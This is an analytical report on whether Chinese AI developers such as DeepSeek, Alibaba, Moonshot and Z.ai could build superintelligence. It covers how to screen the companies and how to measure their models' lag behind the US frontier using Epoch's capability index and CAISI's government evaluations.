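# Which Chinese companies could build superintelligence, and how to assess their position

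## What is being assessed, and the terms it needs

Several Chinese companies train large AI models that come close to the best American ones. Some are established technology groups, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi. Others are younger firms that do little else, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Their main American rivals are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forecasters and governments disagree about whether any of the Chinese companies could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Part of the disagreement is about how far behind these companies are today.

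Estimates from late 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail US ones look incompatible. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the best Chinese models 3% behind, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That same autumn, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, and at the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described it as growing to as much as nine months.

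These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Lea's 3% is the difference between two scores on one test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The 80,000 Hours figure is a time lag across dozens of tests, on which the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A small gap in score can be a long gap in time if the leaders are gaining only a point or two every few months, as happens when a test has few hard questions left for them. The nine-month figure is a projection. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that freely downloadable models were three to six months behind, and assumes that tighter chip rules and better defences against copying will widen the gap.

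The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers. The point of such held-out benchmarks is that developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. The best closed model's lead over the best downloadable one grew from 3 points to 12. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind Lea's 3%, scored 32 on the new index, 45% below the leader's 58.

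### The threshold and the frontier

No superintelligence exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence and means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Companies define AGI differently, so a company's announcement that it has reached AGI is weak evidence of what its AI can do.

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any released model has reached at a given date, which excludes models that developers are using only internally. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using some version of it since 24 February. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because American developers often hold their best models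 back for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two months are one author's guess, and the size of the correction is less certain than its direction.

Lag is the time between a leading model reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. A contender is a company with a non-negligible chance of building superintelligence first, or within about a year of the first. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025 by an average of seven months, which is well within the year allowed for a contender, but the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

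### Three questions that people merge

The record so far is evidence against a Chinese company building superintelligence first. Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, show that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. A Chinese company could be first in the looser sense of topping a public leaderboard, which State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* describes as quite possible, but leading a leaderboard for a week is a much smaller achievement than building superintelligence before anyone else. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the top American developers on every measure, and that different firms will lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in AI video. That might serve China's industry very well, but it would not produce a system that outdoes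 humans at nearly everything unless someone combined the firms' separate strengths.

Most talk of "catching up" is about whether a company could follow the leader within a year. In June, for example, the founder of Z.ai told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model in 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Even if he turns out to be right, Anthropic would still have built its model first.

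Staying a fixed number of months behind the leader can also mean a large gap in capability. By the figure scaling01 uses, the length of software task that leading models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a company seven months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks about 30% as long.

Another question is whether a company could build superintelligence with nobody ahead to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Followers benefit because the leader shows which methods work, its models supply training material, and the price of new specialised datasets falls sharply within a few months. The estimate relies on a rough extrapolation from computing power and on scarce evidence about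 copying, so the exact figures are unreliable.

This distinction affects the argument about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. His conclusion follows only if the Chinese companies keep their speed once the leader slows down. ChinaTalk argues that a good part of their speed comes from the leader, so they would slow down too. A company can therefore be likely to follow within a year but very unlikely to be first. One that falls 14 months behind without help may still build superintelligence, but too late to count as a contender.

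### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Pretraining is the first large training run, and it gives the model its general ability. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each round of predictions. This requires raw text and thousands of chips running for a long time. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American developers pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and neither gains much advantage from the text. Chips give a larger advantage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Epoch AI estimates about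 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek R1 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, about sixteen times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

Post-training shapes the model for particular tasks. Some of it trains the model to imitate good worked answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning suits programming well because a computer can test code by running it. Post-training requires specialised data, practice environments with built-in tasks and scoring, and a lot of chip time to generate the model's many attempts.

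Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7% over the same period, though if total computing power grew about tenfold, the amount used for pretraining would stay roughly the same. Judging a developer by its main pretraining run, as people did after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, now misses most of the work that goes into its models.

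Inference, which means running the finished model for users, takes chip time for every answer. The cost varies widely between models. In an Artificial Analysis test described in the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'*, one complex workload cost $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chips used for inference aren't available to train the next model, but inference also brings in the money that pays for it.

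Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The developer asks the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it can get it) and trains its own model to imitate them. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* explains that the technique is standard across the industry. The dispute is about taking a rival's outputs without permission. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this, and Beijing calls the accusation unfounded. Because distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, it can help a company catch up but does little for one that is already in the lead.

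An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models this way, but "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories. Alibaba's Qwen 4, for example, is closed. Sources often use the terms interchangeably. Epoch AI's seven-month gap is for Chinese models since 2023, while its average of four months, on the same index, is for open-weight models since January 2026. Sources also omit which abilities a figure covers. Tom's Hardware mentions a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence", but the figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and covers only computer-security tasks. The estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also covers only those tasks.

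### The main Chinese releases, January 2025 to November 2026

The exact dates for 2025 come from Epoch AI. Most of those for 2026 come from The Korea Times and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek |
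| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| June 2026 | LongCat 2.0 | Meituan |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | Alibaba |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
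| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek |
| By 27 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights due by 4 November) | Moonshot |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Z.ai |
| By 27 November 2026 | Qwen 4 | Alibaba |

No one company dominates the list, and positions on it change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September. Nearly all the lags above compare the best American model with the best Chinese one, whoever made it, so any particular Chinese company is at least that far behind, and in most months further.

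### Why every measure is a proxy

Nobody can test a company for the ability to build superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists to compare its work with. Existing tests don't measure anything that advanced either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, and that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 despite the alarm it caused. A test score shows what a company could do when it trained that model, but an assessor wants to know whether the company can make the next, larger advance and then the one after that.

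So the assessment relies on several kinds of partial evidence, taken in order. The first step is to choose which companies to look at, and the second is to measure how far their models trail the frontier. The third is to estimate how much of that performance comes from other developers' models, because that help can stop. The fourth is to check whether each company has the computing power, money and researchers it needs for its next model. Applying the same steps to American developers then shows whether the standard is fair. It is worth turning a company's position into a probability only after all of this is done.

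A model's test scores may not show whether its developer can build the next one. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Instead it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that defences against distillation had delayed the larger model and that a new American rule on rented computing power could push it into 2027. Tests of GLM-5.4 can check Z.ai's claim about its performance, but not whether the company will find the chips and training data to finish GLM-5.5.

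## Choosing which companies to assess

Sixteen Chinese companies belong on the starting list. Besides Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, they are five companies that had established businesses before they trained large language models (Baidu, Huawei, Meituan, iFlytek and SenseTime) and four start-ups (MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI).

Sixteen companies are too many to assess in depth, and probably more than the market can support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors during its fundraising this year that China has "far too many" companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. He expects three or four to remain in real competition. His remarks come from Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unofficial recording that he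 has not confirmed.

Outsiders can narrow the list by answering four questions. Does the company pretrain its own large models? Has an independent evaluator placed one of them near the best Chinese models in the past year? Can the company pay for a bigger training run than its last one? Does it say it is aiming for general or superhuman AI? A clear no to any of the first three is a reason to leave a company out, but its stated aims should count for less.

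### Checking the tests from public evidence

A company that adapts another developer's model has not shown that it can make its own. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Cursor, an American coding start-up, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor would therefore fail the pretraining test, however good Composer 2 is.

The usual evidence of pretraining is a technical report or release note that gives the amount of text used, in tokens (short fragments of words). Baidu gives 33.5 trillion tokens for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Huawei gives about 34 trillion for openPangu-2.0-Pro. Meituan says it pretrained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on more than 30 trillion, according to 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型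 LongCat-2.0 发布*. Outsiders can't check these token counts, but they can run the models and examine their design because all three companies have published model weights.

The date of the last full pretraining run also matters, because a company can keep releasing models without doing a new one. Baidu derived ERNIE 5.1, released in May, from the larger ERNIE 5.0 and says its pretraining cost 6% of what comparable models need, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*. Baidu still did the pretraining itself, but ERNIE 5.1 is evidence about the run that produced ERNIE 5.0, not about a new full run.

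A company's own benchmark table can't provide the independent placing. Huawei's technical report for openPangu-2.0-Pro gives scores only for Huawei's two new models, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). An index such as Artificial Analysis's is better evidence, as is LMArena, where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. These sources can disagree. In July, one such ranking put Kimi K3 first in the world, while Artificial Analysis put it third.

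Rankings also go out of date within months. On 15 January, ERNIE 5.0 ranked eighth in the world on LMArena and first among Chinese models, with 1,460 points, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. By May, a preview of ERNIE 5.1 ranked 13th, even though its score was higher, at 1,476 points.

Usage is weaker evidence than either. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one interface, publishes how much each model is used. Gordon notes that at one point in mid-July, six of its top ten models came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. But Chinese models are far cheaper to use than the best American ones, so heavy use shows only that developers find a model good enough for its price. A company that qualifies on usage alone should therefore get only a provisional pass.

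At this stage, the money test can be a rough check for a profitable parent, a stock market listing or a large recent funding round. Losses alone shouldn't rule a company out. Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). It has since listed its shares and released several new models.

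### What the companies say they want

Liang has said the most about his aims. He told investors that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on a Chinese state-owned outlet's account of the meeting. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) gives his sequence of steps. Last year's step was models that reason at length before answering, and this year's is agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Next come models that keep learning as they work, then AI that improves itself, and finally robots. Liang also wants each model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own staff, so that they can build the next one faster.

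Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at the company's cloud conference on 22 September, saying that its Qwen team was working on longer and more complex tasks and advancing toward artificial superintelligence. Alibaba expects the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Wu also claimed "meaningful progress" on having models find their own weaknesses, design experiments and produce new training data. His target may be lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026) describes it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and matching humans would only be AGI.

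Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a mainland China share listing on pursuing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

All of these statements were made to people who could bring the companies money. Liang was talking to investors, Wu to cloud customers, and Zhipu was explaining how it would use new shareholders' cash. Announcing an ambition is also easy. In June Yu Chengdong, the Huawei executive in charge of its Pangu models, admitted that the company had not done well with them and promised to make them first in China and then first in the world. He said the larger new model had only 505 billion parameters because most of Huawei's computing power goes to other Chinese companies and it keeps very little for itself, as 經濟通's *華為發布開源盤古2.0模型* (2026) reports.

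Most Chinese companies may not be trying to build AGI at all. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that they compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They get more out of limited chips, for example by storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which can halve the memory it needs. They give models away to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They also build AI into phones, cars and robots. Brookings attributes this to a shortage of chips and money and to government policy, which favours using AI across industry. Gul draws the same contrast with American companies.

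This is probably right as a description of the industry. It is less useful for choosing companies, because an assessor needs to know whether any single company is an exception, and Brookings names two exceptions, Liang and Wu. Pursuing efficiency is also compatible with pursuing AGI. Liang wants more efficient computation so that DeepSeek can train a larger model on the chips it has, and he says its current models are as large as those chips allow. A company that has given up on AGI for lack of chips might also change its mind if it got them.

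The stronger part of Brookings' case is about products, because chips and engineers that a company assigns to a phone assistant are not available for its next large model. This suggests that looking at what a company has given up is a better test than listening to speeches. DeepSeek has chosen not to work on video generation, 3D or world models (models that simulate an environment), although all three are popular fields. According to Caixin, Moonshot put 80% of its effort into basic model research while its chatbot was losing most of its users. Wu's plan will be the same kind of evidence if Alibaba trains a Qwen model of the size he described.

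So a company's stated aim should be used only to decide close calls. A company that fails on models or money should be left out whatever its aim, and one that passes should be included even if it hasn't stated one. Liang expects general-purpose models for coding and long tasks to lead to AGI, and a company can build those for purely commercial reasons.

### The result

In the table, "provisional" means that the evidence is real but indirect. "Not scored" means that the company's place doesn't depend on that test.

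| Company | Pretrains its own models | Independent placing in the past year | Money for a larger run | Stated aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superintelligence | Full assessment |
| ByteDance | Yes | Provisional (video) | Yes | Not scored | Full assessment |
| Tencent | Yes | Provisional (usage) | Yes | Not scored | Full assessment |
| Xiaomi | Yes | Provisional (usage) | Yes | Not scored | Full assessment |
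| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes, since its 2026 funding round | AGI | Full assessment |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes, from investors | Not scored | Full assessment |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes, from investors | AGI | Full assessment |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes, but slipping | Yes | "Intelligent organization" | Watch |
| Huawei | Yes | No | Yes, but keeps few chips | First in the world | Watch |
| Meituan | Yes | Provisional | Doubtful | Not scored | Watch |
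| MiniMax | Yes | Provisional (usage) | Doubtful | Not scored | Watch |
| StepFun | Yes | No | Doubtful | Not scored | Watch |
| iFlytek | Yes | No | Not scored | Industrial use | Drop |
| SenseTime | Yes | No | Not scored | Not scored | Drop |
| Baichuan | Scaled back | No | Not scored | Healthcare | Drop |
| 01.AI | Stopped in 2024 | No | Not scored | Products for particular industries | Drop |

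The evidence for including ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi is weaker than for the other four companies. ByteDance's best-known success is its video generator, which is a poor guide to general ability, and the evidence for Tencent and Xiaomi is how much developers use their models. All three stay on the list because they can afford a very large training run, and wrongly leaving out such a company would be a worse mistake than assessing one too many. Money may not be enough, though. Liang, who runs DeepSeek, argues that large companies have the resources for frontier research but struggle to organise it, while small start-ups lack the resources and the will. He places DeepSeek between the two, so he is not a neutral judge.

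Of the companies to watch, Baidu is the hardest to place. It has the money, and in January it had the top Chinese model on LMArena. But it has since slipped in the rankings, and in November its chief executive, Robin Li, built his plans around the "intelligent organization" (Baidu, 2026). If a new full-size ERNIE model ranks near the top of the Chinese models, Baidu should move up from this group.

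Huawei is mainly a chip supplier. Its openPangu is meant to show the industry how to get the most out of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). Huawei would become a candidate if it kept far more of its chips for its own models and an outside evaluator then ranked one of those models highly.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Gordon judges the model to be on par with those OpenAI and Anthropic released about four months earlier. If other companies can do the same, American chip rules will hold China back less than intended. Meituan's ability to fund this work is in doubt, however, because it has been through a year-long subsidy war and its shares have fallen below their issue price, according to Momentum Works' *Full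 transcript of Meituan annual shareholder meeting* (2026).

MiniMax still trains foundation models that developers use heavily, but it was losing billions of yuan a year when it applied to list its shares. An independent ranking close to Moonshot's or Z.ai's would be enough to promote MiniMax.

By the end of 2025, StepFun had released 29 models, most of which handle images or sound as well as text. It supplies them to phone makers such as Honor and OPPO. That keeps its pretraining team working, but the company still needs a high ranking in independent evaluations and a clear way to pay for a much larger training run.

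iFlytek released a new model, Spark-X2.6, in October. Its chairman stressed that the model does better in real workplaces than on public benchmarks, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). He may be right, but customers in schools and courts don't need a model at the frontier. SenseTime maintains its own models and drops out for want of a recent independent placing near the leaders. Baichuan and 01.AI have turned to other work.

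### Running the screen on 2023 and 2024

An assessor drawing up this list in 2024 would probably have started with the "Six AI Tigers", the highly valued start-ups of the time (Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI). Adding the obvious large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei) would have made eleven names. That list would have included five of the seven companies that now deserve full assessment, but missed DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

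The list would also have contained two companies that later retreated from foundation models. 01.AI stopped training them in the middle of 2024 and turned to products for gaming and legal services. Baichuan began cutting its spending on them at the end of that year to concentrate on healthcare. In 2023 both would have passed the pretraining test, and their valuations would have suggested that they could pay for more training. Wang Lixing, head of the investment bank China Renaissance, told Caixin that those early valuations rested on speculative hopes for large models, and that investors now look for practical uses. A start-up with a high valuation could pay for its next training run, but might no longer want to a year later.

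Judging companies by popularity would have been just as misleading. Monthly users of Moonshot's Kimi assistant fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million by September 2025. An assessor who dropped Moonshot for this decline would have done so in the year it released Kimi K2, and less than a year before it released Kimi K3.

DeepSeek illustrates a different kind of failure, because most people never assessed it at all. It grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and refused outside investment for years, so it had no funding rounds for the press to report and no valuation to put it among the Tigers. Applying the money test carelessly would have made things worse, since an assessor who found no record of fundraising might have concluded that DeepSeek had no money, when in fact a hedge fund was backing it.

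The same thing has since happened with Xiaomi and Meituan. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens passing through OpenRouter. Reuters reports that Meituan set up its LongCat team in 2023 and launched its first model in late 2025, although Gul dates the company's entry to June 2026. The team worked for about two years before outsiders had a model to test.

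To find companies to assess, an assessor should start with new models. Once a month, they should go through the new entries in the independent rankings and in OpenRouter's usage figures, find out who made each one, and check whether that company did its own pretraining. If it did, it goes on the list, whatever else it sells. This method would have identified Meituan slightly before the official release of LongCat-2.0 on 30 June, because a preview was already among OpenRouter's three most-used models.

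To get more than a few weeks' warning, an assessor has to look at companies that have no notable model yet but have spare cash, a large stock of chips and job advertisements for pretraining researchers. A hedge fund, a phone maker and a delivery company all entered the race without raising money for it as AI start-ups, so anyone relying on venture capital news would have missed them. Even a careful search will miss some companies, so any forecast should reserve some probability for a developer that is not on the list. Seven is a small sample, but two misses are enough to show that this probability shouldn't be zero.

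## Measuring how far a company's models trail the frontier

The next step is to work out how many months each listed company's best model trails the best American ones. This lag is the time between the Chinese model's release date and that of the first American model to score at least as high on the same scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale because it covers dozens of models from both countries. As scaling01 explains, Epoch AI fits a single statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty (the capability needed to score 50% on it) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). Each AI model gets the score that best predicts its results, and a model doesn't need to have taken every test.

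In the edition of Epoch AI's table that runs to December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, which scores 144.9. The lag is 229 days, or about seven and a half months. The table below repeats the calculation for four more models. Its last two rows use a later edition of Epoch AI's table that includes models from 2026.

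| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | First American model at or above it | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | o4-mini (144.9) | 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | o3 (146.8) | 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | 145.3 | o3 (146.8) | 16 April 2025 | 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8 months |
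| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |

Like most published lags, one calculated this way measures how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. It doesn't show how long the Chinese company will take to reach today's best model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 has estimated both for Moonshot. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure, but on its recent trend Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only around 23 December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic launched it. The second figure is longer because Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. Both figures come from this one blogger, and the second relies on a Mythos Preview score converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

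### How much the answer can move

Epoch AI gives an interval around each score, which makes the range of possible lags much wider. DeepSeek-V3.2's interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. If its score were at the bottom of that interval, the lag would be at least ten months, because o3-mini had reached that level by 31 January 2025. If it were at the top, the lag would be a little under five months, because the matching frontier model would be xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

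Qwen3-Max's interval is much wider, from 139.8 to 153.2. At the low end, the lag is nearly eight months or more. At the high end there is no lag, since no American model in the table had reached 153.2 when Qwen3-Max came out. Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass that score, eight weeks later. Qwen3-Max very probably wasn't the best model in the world that September, but we can't rule that out from its score alone. The American models' scores have intervals too, but some of the errors cancel out when comparing two models that took the same tests, because a mistake about a test's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction.

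Another problem is that a small difference in score can change the lag by months, because American records rise in jumps. The last two rows of the table show this. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart, and their scores differ by less than two points, which is small compared with intervals about ten points wide. Yet their lags differ by three months. GLM-5.1 scores just below GPT-5, so it is matched to GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly above GPT-5, so it is matched to a model that came out three months after GPT-5.

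One way around this is to give a model's lag behind the American models ranked just above and just below it. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3 and got a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The other is to draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. A trend line depends less on the luck of one release, but it would also take longer to show a real breakthrough.

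A model's measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from the earlier model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI's table gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date almost four months later. Counting from the announcement would lengthen DeepSeek-V3.2's lag from seven and a half months to more than eleven. Release dates are better because outsiders can test a released model, but using them leaves out American models that developers have finished but not released.

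A measured lag is also correct only on the day the Chinese model comes out. After that, the actual lag grows by a month every month until the company releases a better model. By the time DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, the American models that V3.2 had matched were a year old.

Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months for Chinese models up to 2025 and four months for open-weight models since January 2026. These averages track the best model in each group at any given time, so a single company will usually trail by more. The four-month average corresponds to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from the first to the second. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, so calculating a lag requires release dates.

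Scores also change between editions as Epoch AI adds results. In the later edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 and Qwen3-Max fell from 145.3 to 144.9, which put DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead. DeepSeek-V3.2's lag stayed at seven and a half months because o4-mini's score rose by about as much. Both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, and it sits within the Commerce Department. It runs the models itself and includes some tests that developers can't see. Its method is similar to Epoch AI's but works on individual tasks. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

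p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's capability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when one model is more capable than another by a given amount, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts θ into points, and a model that is 200 points ahead of another has three times the odds.

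In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. So GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds on any task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, and GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. (CAISI later described the same kind of scale as 400 points for ten times the odds. That gives a factor of 14 and still about 93%.)

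The same 460-point gap produces a much larger difference in scores on hard tests than on easy ones. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, the formula predicts about 58% for GPT-5.5. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, it predicts 99.8%, and few tests are large enough to detect the difference. CAISI's results fit this pattern. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, at most four percentage points below GPT-5.5, so an assessor who looked only at those tests would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up. But on PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

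CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Still, DeepSeek's technical report described V4 Pro as trailing the frontier by three to six months, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*.

Much of the disagreement comes from two tests whose questions developers haven't seen. Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 16 points on PortBench and by 17 on the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. On the science and mathematics tests, which are public, V4 Pro was within a point of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. But V4 Pro also lost by 14 points on a cyber test that CAISI describes as public.

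Z.ai's model did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, but at least some of that two-month improvement probably comes from a change of tests. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the GLM-5.2 assessment and added a cyber test. On most of the tests the two assessments share, the models are almost level. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GLM-5.2 scored 75%. The one clear difference is on the shared cyber test, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. GLM-5.2 came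 out almost two months after V4 Pro, so if the two were equally capable, its lag should have been longer.

### Objections to CAISI

CAISI belongs to the American government, which is competing with China, and nobody else can run PortBench, so a sceptic can fairly question CAISI's report that American models do best on it. CAISI replies in the V4 Pro evaluation that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

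If that is true, it rules out the simplest way of rigging the comparison, running many tests and publishing only the ones V4 Pro failed, but it doesn't show that the set of tests was fair. The weighting also affects the comparison, because CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test in its table of results, so it counts for more than any one of the three mathematics tests.

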